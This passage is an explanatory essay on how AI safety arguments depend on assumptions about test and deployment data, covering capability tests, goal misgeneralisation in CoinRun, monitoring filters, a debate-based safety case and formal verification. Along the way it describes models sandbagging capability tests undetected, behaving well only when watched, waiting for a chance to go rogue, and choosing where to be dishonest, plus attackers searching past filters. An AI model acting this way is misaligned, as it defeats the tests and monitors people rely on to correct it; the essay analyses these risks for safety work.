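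Representative tests are the wrong evidence for this argument. Write $c(x)$ for the probability that the model completes the dangerous task under conditions $x$, which include the prompt, the tools and the time allowed. A measured failure rate estimates the average of $c(x)$ over deployment. The inability argument instead requires that

$$\max_{x \in X} c(x) \approx 0,$$

where $X$ contains all the conditions that could arise in deployment. Suppose testers try twenty ways of prompting a model, and it completes the task reliably with one of them and never with the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but a user who finds that one prompt will succeed every time. A random sample of ordinary conversations might not have included the prompt at all. Testers should therefore give the model more help, time and attempts than it would get in use. The test conditions don't have to resemble deployment,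 but they do have to be at least as favourable to the model.

Even under favourable conditions, testers may miss something a model can do if success depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 200 attempts in a row, yet over a million attempts it would succeed about 1,000 times. The testers' evidence is stronger if they can see how the model fails. If it never gets past the first of ten stages, they have some reason to think more attempts wouldn't help.

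Anthropic's August 2026 risk report depends heavily on this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the report's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

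If the reviewers are right, most of the support for safety comes from an argument that gets weaker as models improve. Signs of this appeared earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's capability tests that they no longer showed much about its limits, and the claim that it couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The survey may well be informative, but it gathered staff impressions of the model rather than trying to draw out its full ability.

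By the August report, METR was less sure about the conclusion as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

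A model could also make the argument fail by deliberately doing badly on the tests, as GPT-6 Astra was able to do undetected when testers pushed it. A sound conclusion can also stop holding if someone builds better tools around a released model, because $X$ then grows and the old tests may no longer cover it.

### Training to behave well

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue that it won't cause that harm. One reason to expect this is that the developer trained the model to behave well. That training supports a claim about deployment only if deployment resembles training or what the model learned carries over to different situations.

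An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how the second condition can fail. In the game, an agent jumps over walls and gaps and dodges enemies to reach a coin. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes how Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping and dodging competently.

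Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned, and more training on the same levels wouldn't have helped. The snowy huskies posed the same problem for a classifier. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is merely confused. Plaut gives another example, in which a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If there is a vase on the worktop in deployment, the training data don't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

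If players were going to put coins anywhere, the developer could easily have caught the mistake before release by testing the agent on a random sample of their levels, however different those were from the training levels. So a mismatch between training and deployment may do little harm when the test cases are exchangeable with deployment cases and the developer can tolerate the model failing on them.

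For the worst harms, a developer can't test a system by letting it fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with what he calls dangerous inputs, situations in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue and the developer relies on it to reject that option. Checking this directly means giving the system the option, and if it then takes control, there is no second attempt. Testers therefore have to use safe inputs to predict how the system will behave on dangerous ones, a gap called the safe-to-dangerous shift. Carlsmith emphasises that training also has to take place on safe inputs and work on dangerous ones.

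Several things make this harder. Even in safe situations, developers may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, and may reward lies or cheating that they don't detect. They may also recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away, as is largely the case with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Some situations would be safe to train on but aren't available, such as tasks that take many months. The system may be working against the tests, and nobody understands its internal workings well enough to check directly. Fewer situations are safe as systems improve. For example, a system that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

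Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People can be quite confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. Engineers managed the moon landing without a full rehearsal. A system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it meets, which is much easier than behaving well on all possible ones. And developers can study an AI system in ways psychologists have never been able to study people, by watching it in an enormous number of safe situations, at computer speed, and seeing how each change in training affects what it does.

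Carlsmith also suggests studying similar transitions among safe inputs. A developer might train a model on one set of safe tasks, move it to a very different set, and see whether it still follows instructions. Suppose it did so after each of 30 such moves. If the move to dangerous inputs were a random draw from the same population of moves, we could be 95% confident, by the binomial formula, that the chance of a bad outcome was below 9.5%. A claim about how training generalises can therefore also rest on exchangeability, but between changes of situation rather than individual cases. However, the move to dangerous inputs isn't a random draw, because it is the only one in which going rogue could succeed. A system waiting for such a chance would behave well in all 30 safe moves.

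In its risk report, Anthropic combines several such claims to argue that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company does not know about. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed adversarially, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

Experience with earlier models amounts to a very small test in which each model is one case. If ten earlier models did not have the problem, the upper bound on the chance that the next one has it would still be 26%. Even that bound would require the next model to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable than all of them. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation. The alignment assessment tests the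 current models, so it requires the test cases to be exchangeable with deployment cases, as any measured failure rate does. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage in March 2026, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

### A filter that catches failures

Developers often add a second system that checks the first, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that reads an agent's actions. The argument is then that the model may sometimes fail but the filter will catch it. In probabilities,

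$$P(\text{uncaught failure}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{failure}).$$

The last factor is an average over failures only, so the filter's test needs failures that resemble those in deployment. A random sample of ordinary traffic contains very few failures. If one message in 10,000 is a failure, 200,000 random messages contain about 20, and a filter that catches all 20 could still miss 14% of failures in general. Someone would also have to label all 200,000 messages to find the 20.

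Testers therefore usually write or generate failures themselves. If a filter catches all 1,000 test failures, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3%, but only for the kinds of failure the testers thought of. Ordinary traffic is still useful for measuring false alarms, because it contains plenty of harmless messages. A developer can end up with a much better estimate of the filter's false alarm rate than of its miss rate in deployment.

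The CoinRun agent shows how easily a filter can be unsuited to its task. Plaut and collaborators let such agents hand control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and compared several methods of deciding when to do so. Some of the more sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking for help at random. In CoinRun, only the position of a small yellow object changed, and Plaut suggests that these methods did poorly because most research on detection deals with larger differences in the data.

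Two simple methods did best, with moderate success. One asked for help when the agent gave no action a high probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that spent longer on a level was more likely to ask. This worked only because heading for the wall did no harm in itself. If pursuing the wrong goal had been dangerous, help might have come too late.

People trying to get past a filter make the mismatch worse because they look for its mistakes. Even if a filter misses only 0.3% of attacks, someone who tries 1,000 different attacks, each with an independent 0.3% chance of success, has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The failures that matter are the attacks found through this search, and no sample of first attempts resembles them. The filter may also miss the same cases as the model it checks, just as Butler and Finelli warned that separately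 written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs.

A filter can only catch failures in the traffic it runs on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. If a filter misses at most 0.3% of failures but runs on only 90% of traffic, and failures are spread evenly, then up to 10.3% of them get through. Better test cases can't detect this gap, so someone has to check which traffic the filter runs on.

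### A safety case based on debate

Some safety arguments combine several of these approaches. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. It considers the risk that the agent will commit sabotage, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate between AI systems and continues to train it during deployment. The argument rests on four claims, each with a different relation to the data.

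*The agent has become good at the debate game.* A developer could partly check this result of training with new debates from the same source as the training debates, which would require only the exchangeability that any held-out test assumes. But training can reward only the strategies the agent tries. If the agent never tries a better strategy, perhaps deliberately, its scores will stop improving and training will appear to have finished. The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning guarantees that the agent will try enough of the possible strategies during training.

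*An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.* Whether this is true depends on the rules of the game and the people who judge it. If dishonest arguments could reliably win, it would be false no matter how many debates the developer collected or where they came from. Shah's worry about convincing but wrong justifications applies here. Even if the claim is true, "mostly" allows a small share of dishonest answers on average.

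*The agent will not become much less honest in deployment.* If training stopped at release, the developer would need deployment questions to resemble the training questions, or honesty to generalise to different ones. Buhl and colleagues instead rely on continuing to train the agent during deployment. The questions may then change over time, as with regret bounds, provided that debate still gives the right training signal on the new ones and the agent adapts before much has gone wrong.

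*The setting tolerates some errors.* This claim makes up for the "mostly". It is about what the errors can do, so data on how often they occur can't establish it. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and is dishonest in 1% of them, and the company accepts an important result only if three separate answers support it. If the ten dishonest answers fall at random, the chance that all three answers behind a result are dishonest is less than one in a million. If the agent can choose where to be dishonest, nine answers are enough to fake three important results. The setting therefore has to tolerate the worst ten errors the agent could choose, which is a much stronger condition than tolerating ten typical ones.

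Together, these claims remove the need for a fixed test set that represents all of deployment. The developer instead needs sufficient exploration, judges who aren't systematically misled, retraining that is fast enough, and work in which a few errors do limited damage. An agent that was honest for months could change abruptly, and the argument fails if the agent would have time to do something irreversible before retraining took effect. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and list open research problems that must be solved before the argument becomes compelling.

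### Proofs about every input in a set

Formal verification requires no assumptions about distributions. Someone specifies a set of inputs $X$ and a property, then proves that the model's output has the property for every $x$ in $X$. If the proof is correct, the property holds however often each input in $X$ occurs, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's neural networks take a few measurements, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and recommend whether to turn. Because there are few measurements, engineers can describe a dangerous or harmless situation exactly by giving a range for each one. They can then check, for instance, how a network rates each option whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

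The proof covers the measurements that the network receives. If a faulty sensor reports a nearby aircraft as distant, the network can satisfy the proven property and still give the wrong advice. The property can also be wrong or leave out something important. These problems are much worse for a language model, because nobody can define harmful advice exactly for every possible text.

Certified robustness is a more limited kind of guarantee, for inputs close to a given one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works for large image classifiers. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives that answer to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$,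 where $p$ is above one half, then the answer stays the same for every altered picture within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it with the binomial bound. If the classifier gives the same answer to 1,000 new noisy copies, $p$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and $R$ is about 2.75σ. Like any certificate from a sample, this one needs exchangeability, but here the method guarantees it by drawing the noise from a random number generator.

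The guarantee covers only a small set of pictures. With colour values between 0 and 1 and a σ of 0.25, $R$ is about 0.69. A typical picture for such a classifier has about 150,000 colour values, so changing all of them by more than 0.18%, for example by brightening the picture by 1%, takes it outside the set. The method also guarantees only that the answer won't change. If the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the method can certify that the classifier will make the same mistake on every picture in the set.

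Estimating how often the guarantee will be useful requires an assumption about the distribution of inputs. Cohen and colleagues report that their classifier was provably correct within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test pictures. Each guarantee holds regardless of where the picture came from, but a user who expects the same rate on other pictures is assuming that they are exchangeable with ImageNet's.

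### Distribution shift as an explanation

Plaut argues that distribution shift, a change in the system's environment, is a shared cause of many safety failures. The simplified argument is that developers presumably wouldn't have released a system that did bad things in training, so if it does bad things in deployment, the likely reason is some difference between training and deployment.

Plaut gives varied examples of distribution shift. Networks that learned to detect pneumonia at one hospital did worse on X-rays from others. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Jailbreaks are a shift that people create on purpose. Plaut also describes deceptive AI this way. If a system behaves well only when someone is watching, the relevant shift is from supervised to unsupervised situations.

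One objection is that attributing a catastrophe to distribution shift explains nothing. A system that causes a catastrophe in deployment can't have caused it in training, or nobody would have released it, so every such catastrophe involves a distribution shift by definition. The real world is also always changing, so the label doesn't narrow down the causes, and it may even point to the wrong one. For example, humans became dangerous to other species mainly because of their intelligence, and their environment changed because that intelligence let them transform it.

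The claim that this is true by definition seems wrong if "shift" has its statistical meaning. Daniel's model, which has a tiny, constant chance of giving a catastrophic answer, could easily pass its tests and then cause a catastrophe without any change in distribution. Plaut accepts exceptions of this kind, where a fault was present all along but was too rare to notice. He also excludes faults that developers knew about and tolerated, most privacy problems, and harm from interactions between agents that are each safe on their own.

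The objection's claim that some shift is nearly always present is better supported. But a shift explains a harm only if it contributed to it, and sometimes the contribution can be measured. In the example with groups A and B, the change in the mix explains 7.6 percentage points of the 10.5% failure rate, and the other 2.9 would have occurred without it. The logo from a hospital's new scanner is also a shift, but it explains none of the failures if the model ignores it.

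The example of human intelligence shows that explaining why a system did harm is different from explaining why the evidence gave no warning. A change in environment is a poor explanation for harm done by a capable system with bad aims. Plaut agrees that a system that aims at safety and falls short differs importantly from one that never had that aim. But a mismatch between test and deployment is often a good explanation for the lack of warning. Someone who had watched early humans only in their original surroundings would have badly underestimated the danger they posed to other species.

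Plaut's simplified argument also leaves out testing, because it compares deployment with training. Developers decide whether to release a system largely based on tests. The CoinRun agent's training levels were unlike the levels where the coin was placed at random, but testing it on the random-coin levels would have stopped its release. For a harmful system to be released, something must also have gone wrong with the test. The test may have been unlike deployment, too small, included in the training data, or marked by people who couldn't recognise the failure. The developer may also have kept training the model after the test, so that the result described an earlier version.

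These faults have different remedies, and "distribution shift" covers only some of them. Plaut's framing is most useful where it leads to something a developer can try, such as training agents to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Results on CoinRun suggest that this works only moderately well so far. When assessing a particular safety argument, naming the two sets of cases that must match, if any, is more informative.

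| Safety argument | What it assumes about distributions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The measured failure rate is low | Test and deployment cases are exchangeable, and the test is independent of training | Different cases or software in use, leaked test cases, a model that recognises tests |
| The system can't do the dangerous thing | No match, but test conditions at least as favourable to the model as any in deployment | Deliberate underperformance, better prompts or tools after the test |
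| Training taught it to behave well | Deployment resembles training, or good behaviour carries over | A different goal that earned the same reward in training |
| A filter will catch failures | The failures in the filter's test resemble those it will meet | New kinds of failure, persistent attackers, traffic that bypasses the filter |
| Debate and continued training keep it honest enough | No fixed distribution, but retraining that keeps up with changes | Misled judges, untried strategies, a few well-chosen errors |
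| A proof covers every input in a set | None inside the set | A wrong specification, an input outside the set |
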